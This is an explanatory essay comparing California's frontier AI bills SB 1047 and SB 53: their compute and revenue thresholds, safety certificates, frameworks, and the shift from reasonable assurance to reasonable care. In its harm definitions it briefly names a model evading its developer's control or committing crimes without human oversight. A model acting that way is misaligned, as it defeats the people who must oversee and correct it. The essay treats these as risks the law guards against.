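# From safety certifications to published safety frameworks in California's frontier AI bills

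## The two bills and four ways to regulate a dangerous product

Senate Bill 1047 and Senate Bill 53 are California bills about the catastrophic risks of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Few of the many state AI bills deal with catastrophic risk, and SB 53 was the first of those few to become law, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Wiener has since won Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026).

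The bills share an aim but differ in method. Early versions of SB 1047 would have made some developers certify to the state, under penalty of perjury, that they could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in a model. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they handle catastrophic risk. The slogan for this approach, "trust but verify", comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Newsom's request. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes a division of labour in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and public bodies check their claims.

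### From introduction to law

SB 1047 changed considerably as it moved through the legislature. The March 2024 version relied on a "positive safety determination", a developer's finding that it could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities. A developer making that finding had to certify it under penalty of perjury, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The mid-April version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), calls the determination a "limited duty exemption". By June the exemption was being removed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). In August, a softer standard for the developer's safeguards, "reasonable care", replaced "reasonable assurance", and an unsworn statement of compliance replaced the sworn certification.

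In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that expanded SB 53 into a disclosure law for the largest AI companies (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The dates below for SB 1047 come from the bill trackers FastDemocracy (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024) and LegiScan (*Bill Texts*, 2024). The dates of SB 53's introduction and enactment come from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

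| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 16 April 2024 | The positive safety determination becomes the limited duty exemption |
| 21 May 2024 | The Senate passes the bill |
| 18 June 2024 | An Assembly committee considers amendments that remove the exemption |
| 19 and 22 August 2024 | Last amendments |
| 28 and 29 August 2024 | The Assembly, then the Senate, pass the final text |
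| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| June 2025 | Newsom's working group publishes its final report |
| 9 July 2025 | Wiener expands SB 53 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |

### Which models and which companies

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind chatbots, that is trained on a broad data set and can be adapted to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model at the leading edge. Since "leading edge" is hard to define in a statute, both bills instead used the amount of computation that goes into training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. (An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication.) SB 1047 also had rules for operators of large computing clusters, meaning those able to perform at least 10^20 operations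 per second. Even at its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster of that minimum size would need a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, to reach the training threshold.

The California Legislature's enrolled *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final version, defines a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model, or trained it further on additional data, came under the bill if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The cost requirement was added late. The March version had none, and it also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as those above the computation threshold. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computation thresholds by regulation, but the dollar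 amounts would have changed only with inflation or by a new law.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, with no minimum training cost. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" also had gross revenues above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenues, in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers must write a framework. The others must publish a short transparency report with each new model (release date, languages, intended uses and the like) and report serious incidents, though the civil penalty clause names only large frontier developers. The revenue threshold was $100 million before the legislature raised it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's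 *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

Replacing the cost test with a revenue test changed which companies face the full set of duties. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that spent $300 million on one training run above 10^26 operations would have been fully covered by SB 1047, but SB 53 requires little of it beyond the short report. A company with a billion dollars in revenue that crossed the same threshold for $60 million, because computing had become cheaper, would have been exempt from SB 1047 but must meet every duty in SB 53. The cost test measures how expensive a model is to train, while the revenue test reflects a company's ability to bear the paperwork rather than the danger of what it builds. According to the Center for Data Innovation, New York's own frontier law, the RAISE Act, began with a $100 million cost floor, which the state dropped in March 2026 for California's wording. The Center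 also points out that a broad threshold burdens fairly harmless models, while a narrow one lets risky models through.

### The harms each bill had in view

SB 1047 was about "critical harm", and the final text lists four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that somebody builds or uses with the model's help;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
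- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill put no number on "mass casualties".

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The threshold for people was still 100 in July 2025, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or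 conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California's SB 53*, presents the numbers and the three acts as if either were enough by itself, but the statute requires both.

Both definitions exclude harm from information that people could find elsewhere and harm to which the model did not materially contribute, but they differ in what they cover. Suppose a criminal gang shuts down a power grid by following a model's step-by-step instructions. SB 1047 explicitly covered that case. SB 53's definition appears not to, because humans direct the attack and the clause on expert help mentions only weapons. SB 53 also lists a model's escape from control as a separate category, which SB 1047 did not.

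The bills also use their definitions differently. Under SB 1047, a developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 mostly uses catastrophic risk to define what a company must assess, write about and be truthful about.

### Four legal instruments

Lawmakers have dealt with dangerous products for a long time, and four of their usual instruments are enough to describe both bills.

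A safety certificate is a signed statement that a product meets a standard. For example, a mechanic inspects a car and signs a form confirming it is roadworthy, and the owner may then drive it. The mechanic is responsible for the form's accuracy. If the brakes were worn through when the mechanic signed, the form was false, whether or not anybody crashed.

A duty of care doesn't require anyone to sign anything. California's general rule, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's paraphrase of the Civil Code, is that people are responsible for injuries they cause by "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person. A grocer who leaves spilled oil on the floor all afternoon has broken the duty if a customer slips. No regulation sets how often the grocer must mop. A court decides afterwards what a reasonable grocer would have done, so the grocer has to guess beforehand. In *Guide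 to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this duty the default standard in common law, the body of rules that judges have built up case by case.

A duty to disclose requires the seller to tell buyers or the state certain facts, but does not otherwise restrict the sale. A biscuit maker, for example, must print the sugar content on the packet but can use as much sugar as it likes.

The last instrument is a duty to keep one's own published promises, where the seller sets the standard and the state enforces it. Suppose no law requires a shop to offer refunds, but it puts up a sign offering them within 30 days. This kind of law still requires the shop to honor the sign for as long as it is up.

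Both bills used several of these methods together. The table's SB 1047 provisions come from the final text, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces.

| Instrument | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Yearly statement of compliance, signed by a senior officer; yearly audit report, signed by the auditor | None |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care against critical harm; no release at an unreasonable risk | None with legal force |
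| Duty to disclose | Publish the safety and security protocol and the audit report, with redactions; report incidents within 72 hours | Publish the framework and transparency reports, with redactions; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Duty to keep one's own promises | Carry out the protocol "as written" | Implement and comply with the framework |

The bottom row is easy to overlook in accounts that contrast the two bills. SB 1047 already required a developer to write, publish and follow its own safety plan, called the safety and security protocol. By the end, its certificate also covered less. The officer who signed the statement of compliance vouched that the company had complied with the law, not that the model was safe, and had to include an assessment of the risk that the protocol might prove insufficient.

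SB 1047 was distinctive in tying the instruments together. The protocol had to contain protections that would satisfy the duty of care if the developer carried them out. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers of similar models. A developer could therefore have followed its protocol fully and still broken the law because the protocol required too little.

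SB 53 keeps the promise but removes that tie. The Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Brookings reads the law more generously and argues that its catastrophic-risk standard turns debates about AI safety into a duty of care that courts can evaluate. The text gives this reading little support. The words "due care" appear once, in the opening findings, where the legislature expresses a hope about how developers will behave. The penalty clause covers missing or deficient documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework, but not carelessness.

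### Why a duty to speak and an unclear duty raise constitutional questions

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, which courts read to include the freedom to stay silent. Government therefore needs a justification for compelling speech, much as it does for restricting it, and companies share in this protection. Certificates, labels and published safety plans raise the problem of compelled speech because they require words, while the grocer's duty to mop does not. How serious the problem is depends a good deal on what must be said. Grams of sugar are a measurable fact that few manufacturers would dispute. Whether an AI model poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties is a judgement on which experts disagree, so a developer who must sign a statement about it may have to endorse a view it does not hold. A frontier AI framework falls between these cases because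 the company describes its own practices in its own words, but the state picks the ten topics and requires the company to address all of them.

An unclear duty may violate a different guarantee, the Fourteenth Amendment's rule that a state may not take a person's property, fines included, without due process of law. Due process includes fair warning of what the law requires. If a road sign said "drive at a suitable speed" instead of "65 miles per hour", drivers would have to guess how to avoid a fine, and each police officer could decide what the law was. Courts can strike down a law as void for vagueness for either reason. SB 1047 invited this objection because it attached large penalties to conduct defined with words such as "reasonable" and "unreasonable", applied to disasters that had never happened. The penalties were up to 10 percent of the cost of the training computation for a first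 violation and up to 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a newly trained model just over the cost floor. However, negligence law has used the word "reasonable" for generations, and ordinary businesses operate under it. A duty to keep one's own promises looks safer, since the company wrote the rule and so has notice of it. But a framework that promises only "appropriate" safeguards may leave a court as unsure what the company owed as a vague statute would.

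## The safety certificate in SB 1047

The legislature rewrote the certificate in SB 1047 several times between February and August 2024, so people arguing about it may well be referring to different texts. The versions below changed it most.

| Version | Finding about the model | Filings expressly under penalty of perjury | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Positive safety determination | Certificate before training | Frontier Model Division |
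| 16 April | Limited duty exemption, same test | Certificates before training, after training and every year | Frontier Model Division |
| 5 June | Limited duty exemption, on "reasonable assurance" | The same three | Frontier Model Division |
| 3 July | None | Certificates of compliance at first release and every year | Frontier Model Division, now under a board |
| Final text | None | None (the statements of compliance are unsworn) | Attorney General |

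### What the developer had to find

As Wiener introduced it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) let a developer make a positive safety determination if the developer could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability or might be close to having one. In making that determination, the developer had to allow for a reasonable margin for safety and for post-training modifications.

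A model had a hazardous capability if people could use it to enable one of the listed harms in a way that would be significantly harder without access to a covered model. The list was an early version of the bill's critical harms. Its entries for cyberattacks and for crimes by an autonomous model mentioned only financial damage, not casualties. Because the comparison was with a world that had no covered models, a lab couldn't excuse its model by pointing out that a competitor's covered model gave the same help.

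Post-training modification meant any change to a model's capabilities after training ended, including further training, giving the model tools or data, removing its safeguards, and building it into other software. The definition of hazardous capability likewise covered capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate them. The developer therefore had to rule out hazardous capabilities that skilled outsiders could produce by modifying the model, as well as those it had at release.

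The bill did not specify how large the margin for safety had to be. Suppose a lab decides that a model becomes hazardous at 60 correct answers out of 100 on a test of weapons knowledge, and its model gets 35. If expert fine-tuning usually adds about 15, the lab should treat the model's score as 50. It must then decide whether 50 "comes close" to 60, and the bill contained no rule for deciding this. The bill also did not define "reasonably exclude", though the phrase plainly required less than proof.

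### Before training, and again after it

A developer could first make the determination before training started, when there was no model to test, so the determination was a forecast. The February text described one way to make it, which was to compare the planned model with an existing one. The planned model had to be expected to score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than either a smaller model that "manifestly lacks" hazardous capabilities or another model that already had a determination. The California Legislature's 8 April text also required the planned model to have no greater general capability than the model it was compared with.

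This suited companies catching up with the leaders more than the leaders themselves. It also had two weaknesses. First, Wiener explained the computation threshold by saying that a model's average performance follows training computation fairly predictably, while its performance on any single task is harder to predict. So a developer might forecast the overall score correctly and still be surprised by one dangerous skill. Second, one lab's determination could depend on another's. If one lab wrongly cleared a model, a second lab could clear its own model just by showing that it was weaker.

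After making the finding, the developer sent the state a certificate, under penalty of perjury, that gave the basis for its conclusion. It could then skip most of the bill's safety duties, but a few obligations remained, such as reporting certain incidents and publishing prices for access to the model.

A developer that couldn't make the determination was free to train the model anyway, but first it had to:

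- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers;
- build in the ability to shut down every copy in its control;
- follow applicable guidance from standards bodies, the state and industry practice;
- write a safety and security protocol, carry it out, review it every year and give the state a copy;
- hold off training if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

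A developer had a second chance to claim the exemption after training, based on its own tests of the model. Its protocol had to specify in advance the tests and the results that would be good enough to exclude a hazardous capability. It also had to explain how the tests accounted for fine-tuning by outside experts, in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a developer whose tests found no hazardous capability could claim the exemption and needed only to send in paperwork on its process. The paperwork included the methods and results, and could arrive up to 30 days after the model went on sale.

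If the tests found a hazardous capability, or could not reasonably rule one out, the developer could still release the model as long as it had reasonable safeguards against critical harm and no unreasonable risk remained. Each year the developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to certify that the company was complying with these rules. The certification also had to describe the hazardous capabilities the model had or might have, and assess the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent harm.

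A model without a positive safety determination could still go on sale, with more duties attached, so the certificate was not a licence. An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the February design was a catch-22, in which a developer had to train a model to test it but could not train it before declaring it safe. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for the hearing on 2 April, responds that the bill only required developers to determine whether they could make a positive determination. The committee expected that most developers could not make one before training.

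### When the finding was wrong

Amendments in March covered developers that made a good faith error in a determination before training. Such a developer still counted as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the duties it had skipped.

An unreasonable determination did not protect the developer. If the determination was inaccurate because the developer had ignored a reasonably foreseeable risk, or a foreseeable weakness in its tests, the developer had owed the full set of duties all along. Under the bill's narrow definition, a risk or weakness was foreseeable only if, by the time of release, it had been identified by another developer of a comparable model, a government body such as the federal AI Safety Institute, or a standards or testing organization that such a body had cited. The Attorney General could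 sue, and a court could impose a civil penalty for a first violation of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor. A court could also order the developer to delete the model, but only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

### The Frontier Model Division

Companies would send their certificates to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology. Its staff would review the yearly certifications, publish summaries of their findings, advise the Attorney General on possible violations, and issue guidance and standards. Filing fees would help pay for the work. But the California Legislature gave the Division no power to approve or reject a certificate, so the company that built a model would also judge it.

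The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, objected to this arrangement. In comments that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, it said technology companies should not be "grading their own homework" and recommended that either the Division or independent auditors check compliance. By the time the Senate passed it in May, the bill also required the Division to issue guidance by July 2026 on the technical thresholds and benchmarks for the exemption, according to *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, a newsletter post. This guidance might have supplied the numbers missing from the bill.

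### A new name, and more oaths

On 16 April the positive safety determination became the limited duty exemption. The test stayed almost word for word the same, but in the text on FastDemocracy, a developer "may" determine whether a model qualifies, where earlier versions had "shall". The old name suggested that the state wanted everybody to declare their models safe, while the new one made clear that the finding excused a developer from some duties and that nobody had to claim it.

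The same April amendments added the words "under penalty of perjury" to the post-training and yearly certifications. Until then, only the certificate before training was expressly under penalty of perjury. Two weeks earlier, the committee had suggested that Wiener might harmonize the certifications across the stages of development. This mattered more than the change of name, because a developer that didn't want to swear that its model lacked hazardous capabilities could decline the exemption, but it would then have to swear every year that it was complying with the law.

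Amendments on 5 June changed the test, requiring the developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. According to the text on FastDemocracy, reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. The amendments also narrowed what counted as a derivative of somebody else's model. A model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the original training computation counted as a separate model. For an original trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25.

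In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that eliminated the exemption, and the 20 June version of the bill included them. From then on, every developer of a covered model had the same duties. A company could no longer avoid them by certifying that its large model was clearly weaker than models already in public use. The $100 million cost floor, added on 5 June, lessened the effect of this change by excluding cheaper models from the bill altogether.

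The certificate remained after the exemption was removed, but developers no longer had to swear that a model lacked a hazardous capability. Instead, the 3 July text on FastDemocracy required a developer to certify its compliance under penalty of perjury within 30 days of first releasing a model, and again each year while the model remained in use. The yearly certificate also had to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed, the tests behind the certification and any outside parties the officer had relied on. The text also moved the Frontier Model Division to the Government Operations Agency, under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models.

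### The oath comes out

The August amendments, which followed a letter from the AI company Anthropic asking for changes, abolished the Division and removed the oath. In the final text on FastDemocracy, the filing is a "statement of compliance" that goes to the Attorney General. The chief technology officer or someone more senior must still sign it and explain how the company checked its compliance, and the deadlines are the same. The amendments also kept the board, with nine members, but its job was to approve regulations instead of supervising an office that read certificates.

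The legal difference shows in the bill's official summary. Earlier versions carried a notice that the bill would create a "state-mandated local program" because it expanded the crime of perjury, and prosecuting and jailing people costs local governments money. The final version has no such notice. *California Senate Passes SB 1047* points out that the Senate Appropriations Committee had taken the possibility of prison seriously enough to list "increased incarceration costs" among the bill's expenses.

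Without the oath, a false statement would have carried much less risk. The final text allowed the large civil penalties only for violations that caused death, injury, or loss of property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. If an officer signed a false statement and no such harm or threat resulted, the Attorney General could still have sought a court order against the company, but the officer would not have faced a perjury charge under the bill.

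### A clean test and a later fine-tune

Suppose a lab finishes training a large model in May 2024, with the 16 April text in force. It hires biologists and engineers to fine-tune the model and try to make it help with a weapon. They spend two months trying and fail. The lab claims the exemption, swears to its methods and results, and publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and alter it. Eight months later, a university group fine-tunes the model on a specialist data set, and the altered model gives the help that the lab's experts could not get.

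Under the bill, the original model had a hazardous capability all along, because the definition counts capabilities that appear only when outside experts fine-tune a model to demonstrate them. The lab's conclusion was wrong, but its oath was true. The lab had sworn to its basis for finding that it could *reasonably exclude* the capability, and to the tests it ran and their results, not that the capability was absent. Those statements were true when the officer signed and remain true after the university's discovery. The oath would have been false if the lab had left out a test run that elicited the capability, or had reported two months of work when its experts had worked for two days.

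The exemption depends on whether the lab's determination was reasonable. If a rival had found before the release that this kind of data set could bring out such capabilities, the determination was probably unreasonable. In that case, the lab had owed the full duties since before it released the model. With non-labor development costs of $150 million, a first violation could cost it up to $15 million, even though its oath was honest. If nobody had identified the problem before the release, the determination was reasonable and the lab had broken no duty by relying on it.

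The bill did not provide well for what should happen next. The clause on good-faith errors didn't help, since it covered determinations made before training and expired 30 days after training ended. The lab could no longer reasonably exclude the capability, so it arguably lost the exemption on the day of the discovery, but the bill had no procedure for withdrawing an exemption. Even a full shutdown would reach only the copies under the lab's control. The university group had no duty to test or certify its version, because the bill placed those duties on developers of non-derivative models.

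Before 16 April, the bill did not expressly require the post-training certificate to be sworn. Under the July text, the lab's officer would have sworn that the company had complied with the law, including the rule against releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The university's discovery would not have proved that oath false either, but a prosecutor would have had more to examine, because the officer would have sworn to a legal conclusion as well as to test results.

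### Can anyone certify a negative?

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) objected that developers had to certify their determinations under penalty of perjury when the required certainty was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". In a broader complaint that the Senate Judiciary Committee reproduces, Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the certification requirements "hopelessly unworkable" and said developers would have to engage in "speculative fiction" about imagined threats, including what third parties might do with their models.

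This argument has some merit. A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but failing to find one may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough or didn't know the right technique. The fine-tuning case above is an example, and no testing budget would completely rule out missing a capability in this way.

Supporters replied that the oath had never required such certainty. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), opponents misrepresented both the confidence threshold and the meaning of perjury. In California, a person commits perjury by willfully stating as true a material matter that they know to be false, so an executive who accurately reports careful tests but turns out to be wrong has not committed perjury. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, on the bill's campaign site, similarly describes developers who run safety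 tests and "reasonably determine" that a model lacks specific, highly hazardous capabilities.

The reply is mostly right about the criminal law, but California's Penal Code also treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement they know to be false. An officer who swore that "this model cannot help anyone build a weapon" would therefore have been taking a risk. The bill did not require such an unqualified statement. "Reasonably exclude" is already a qualified claim about the developer's evidence, and a competent lawyer would have limited the certificate to what the company had tested and found. The compliance certificate of July was in some ways more awkward to sign, since an officer may know what the tests showed without knowing whether a court would call the safeguards reasonable. The required account of how the officer had checked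 would have helped here too, by showing the basis for the oath.

The reply does less to answer the practical worry that an honest executive could be investigated after a disaster, with prosecutors reading old emails for signs of doubt. The need to prove knowledge protects that executive only from conviction. A cautious company might have declined the exemption for that reason alone, however good its tests were, and accepted the full duties. After 16 April, the full duties also required a yearly oath. Removing the perjury clause did not settle the separate First Amendment question of whether the state could compel such a signature.

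## Reasonable assurance and reasonable care

SB 1047 set no numerical limit on how dangerous a model could be. It applied a general standard to the developer's safeguards instead, and that standard changed in August 2024. Until then, the bill required the developer's safety plan to provide reasonable assurance against catastrophe. Afterward, it required the developer to take reasonable care to prevent one. Assurance concerns how confident the developer can be in the result, while care concerns how the developer behaves. A restaurant that buys wild mushrooms from a good supplier and inspects every box has probably taken reasonable care. Whether it can be reasonably sure that none of them is poisonous depends on how reliably an inspection detects poisonous mushrooms.

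### What needed assurance

The California Legislature's February 2024 text required a safety and security protocol to provide reasonable assurance that a developer who followed it would either produce no model with a hazardous capability or have safeguards good enough to prevent critical harms. The text used a separate phrase, "reasonably exclude", for the model itself and the tests for it.

The California Legislature's 5 June text put "reasonable assurance" in both places, so one standard covered the model, the tests and the protocol. This lasted about two weeks, until the limited duty exemption was removed on 20 June. From then until August, under the text proposed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to identify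 tests and test results that would give the same assurance about the model and its derivatives.

In February, the safeguards had to be sufficient to prevent critical harms, with no allowance for small risks. By June, they only had to be sufficient to prevent an *unreasonable risk* of those harms, so a developer could accept some danger if a reasonable person would accept it too.

The bill's only definition of reasonable assurance was that it did not mean full or practical certainty. This left unclear whether a developer who was 60 percent, or 90 percent, confident in its safeguards had done enough.

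The phrase has a longer history in auditing. An auditor seeks reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, and the profession's standards describe this as a high, but not absolute, level of assurance. A lighter review gives only "limited assurance". If a court had adopted the auditors' meaning, developers would have had to meet a high standard under SB 1047. But auditors have detailed rules about what accounts must contain and how much evidence is enough, and people testing AI models in 2024 had nothing comparable. The bill's definition did not mention auditing, so a court could also have interpreted the phrase without relying on the auditors' meaning.

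### Was it "virtually impossible"?

Opponents often described the standard as a demand for certainty. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* argued that the limited duty exemption would make developers "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. According to Brookings, Caltech researchers called this degree of confidence "virtually impossible" in a letter against the bill.

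Brookings agrees that nobody could prove a model safe in every possible use, but replies that the bill never required such proof. When the Caltech letter came out, the bill already contained the definition, which did not require certainty. Brookings thinks this misreading probably helped get the standard removed.

Brookings is right about the wording, but a narrower version of the objection still stands. Because tests can miss a capability, a lab might be unable to reach even moderate confidence about a model close to the dangerous level, however much it spent on tests. A supporter of the bill could answer that such a lab should hold the model back or limit who can use it, and that the standard existed for this situation. The two sides would then disagree about whether the developer or the public should bear the consequences of that uncertainty, rather than about whether anyone can prove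 a negative.

### What reasonable care requires

Reasonable care is the duty in negligence law to be as careful as a reasonable person would be in the same situation. Good intentions are not a defence. A driver who honestly believed that 60 miles per hour was safe on an icy street is still negligent if a reasonable driver would have slowed down.

Mowshowitz stresses that the standard does not require the maximum possible precautions, because a court weighs a precaution's cost against the good it would have done. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947: leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, *B*, is less than *P* × *L*, the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a set of tests costs $1 million and would halve a 1 percent chance of a $500 million disaster. The tests are worth 0.005 × $500 million, or $2.5 million, so a reasonable lab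 runs them. If the original chance was only 0.1 percent, they are worth $250,000 and the lab may skip them. Juries don't have to use this formula, and nobody has a reliable figure for *P* for AI catastrophes. Two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of ten, which in this example is enough to change whether a reasonable lab would run the tests.

Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, gives the sponsors' reason for the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He writes that models can behave in unexpected ways and that developers could not foresee every potential harm. Under a related amendment, the protocol no longer had to name specific tests before training began. The final version required only a testing procedure at that stage, and the developer recorded the specific tests before release.

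Supporters also presented reasonable care as nothing new. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that tort law already makes people pay for foreseeable harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The bill added a list of factors for a court to consider. In the California Legislature's final text, three of them concerned the developer's protocol: its quality, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with competitors' protocols. The fourth was how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks. All four were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could not win just by showing that its protocol was as good as its competitors'.

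Outside guidance had less force in the final version than at the start. In February a developer without a positive safety determination had to implement all "covered guidance", which included guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as well as industry best practices and standards that experts in universities and nonprofits generally recognized. The June text dropped the academic and nonprofit experts. In the final text a developer only had to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from NIST and similar bodies. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) overstated the requirement when it reported that the new standard included elements such as adherence to NIST's safety standards. Mowshowitz calls "shall consider" a weak standard and takes it to mean that guidance helps show what is reasonable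 but isn't binding.

This left developers without a checklist. *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real*, a post on the Accountable AI newsletter, concedes the lack of bright lines but argues that a flexible standard suits a field whose methods keep changing. Mowshowitz adds that developers would like the alternatives less, because either the government would choose their tests and precautions or they would be liable for any harm, however careful they had been. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), opponents still complained of "regulatory ambiguity", citing, for example, the difficulty of working out the average market price of computing, on which the bill's cost threshold depended.

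Brookings thought that reasonable assurance probably required more confidence and more care, while reasonable care had hundreds of years of precedent. It expected the change to bring "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment". That seems a fair description of the tradeoff, although the precedents come from familiar activities like driving and surgery. Lawyers can use them to predict how a court would approach the question, but not what it would decide about a kind of accident that has never happened.

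### The duties in the bill as passed

The final text kept the duties to protect a model against theft and misuse and to be able to shut it down. Most of the other duties before training concerned the protocol. Besides describing protections that would amount to reasonable care, it had to:

- state its requirements objectively, and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them;
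- describe a testing procedure for the model and its derivatives, covering the risk that somebody might modify the model or use it to create another one;
- explain when the developer would shut the model down;
- explain how the developer could change the protocol.

The developer had to review the protocol every year and put senior staff in charge of carrying it out. It also had to publish the protocol, with redactions only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential information, and publish an updated copy within 30 days of any material change. The publication requirement was added to the bill only in August. Calvin explains that developers would previously have sent their protocols to the Frontier Model Division, and that the sponsors turned to publication when they gave up the Division.

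Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place and to make sure people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting harm, back to the model.

Finally, the developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Earlier versions had told the developer to "refrain" from releasing such a model. The Assembly committee consulted a dictionary and worried that this only obliged developers to try their best, so its June amendments changed the wording to "shall not". The June text covered an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause or enable a critical harm, and the final text softened this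 to "will". The final text also widened the ban to cover any use beyond training the model, reasonably evaluating it or complying with the law. The law firm Foley (2024) had observed in July that the bill did not mention private use, which left companies unsure about models they kept in-house. Under the final wording, a lab that used a dangerous model to write its own software would have broken the ban even if it never sold the model.

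The ban did not mention reasonable care. If a lab tested a model thoroughly and missed a danger that nobody could have found, it would have taken reasonable care but might still have released a model with an unreasonable risk. The *Section-By-Section Summary* defines an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which does little to clarify the term. The ban did not specify whether to judge the risk by what a competent developer could have known at the time. A court would probably have done so, since negligence law works that way, and the lab would then not have violated the ban.

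### When the whole industry is careless

Suppose six labs build comparably powerful models. They all use the same short set of multiple-choice questions to check whether their models could help with biological weapons. Everyone in the field, including the labs' own staff, knows that the questions are a poor test of whether a model could guide a novice through real laboratory work. One lab writes this test into its protocol, follows the protocol exactly and releases its model.

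The lab almost certainly fails under reasonable assurance. Its protocol has to justify some confidence that the model does not pose an unreasonable risk, and a test that everyone knows is weak can't do that. The questions are no more informative because the other five labs use them too. The spring versions of the bill led to the same result more directly, because they treated an inaccurate claim to the exemption as unreasonable if the developer had ignored a weakness that another developer had already identified. That clause was dropped in June along with the exemption.

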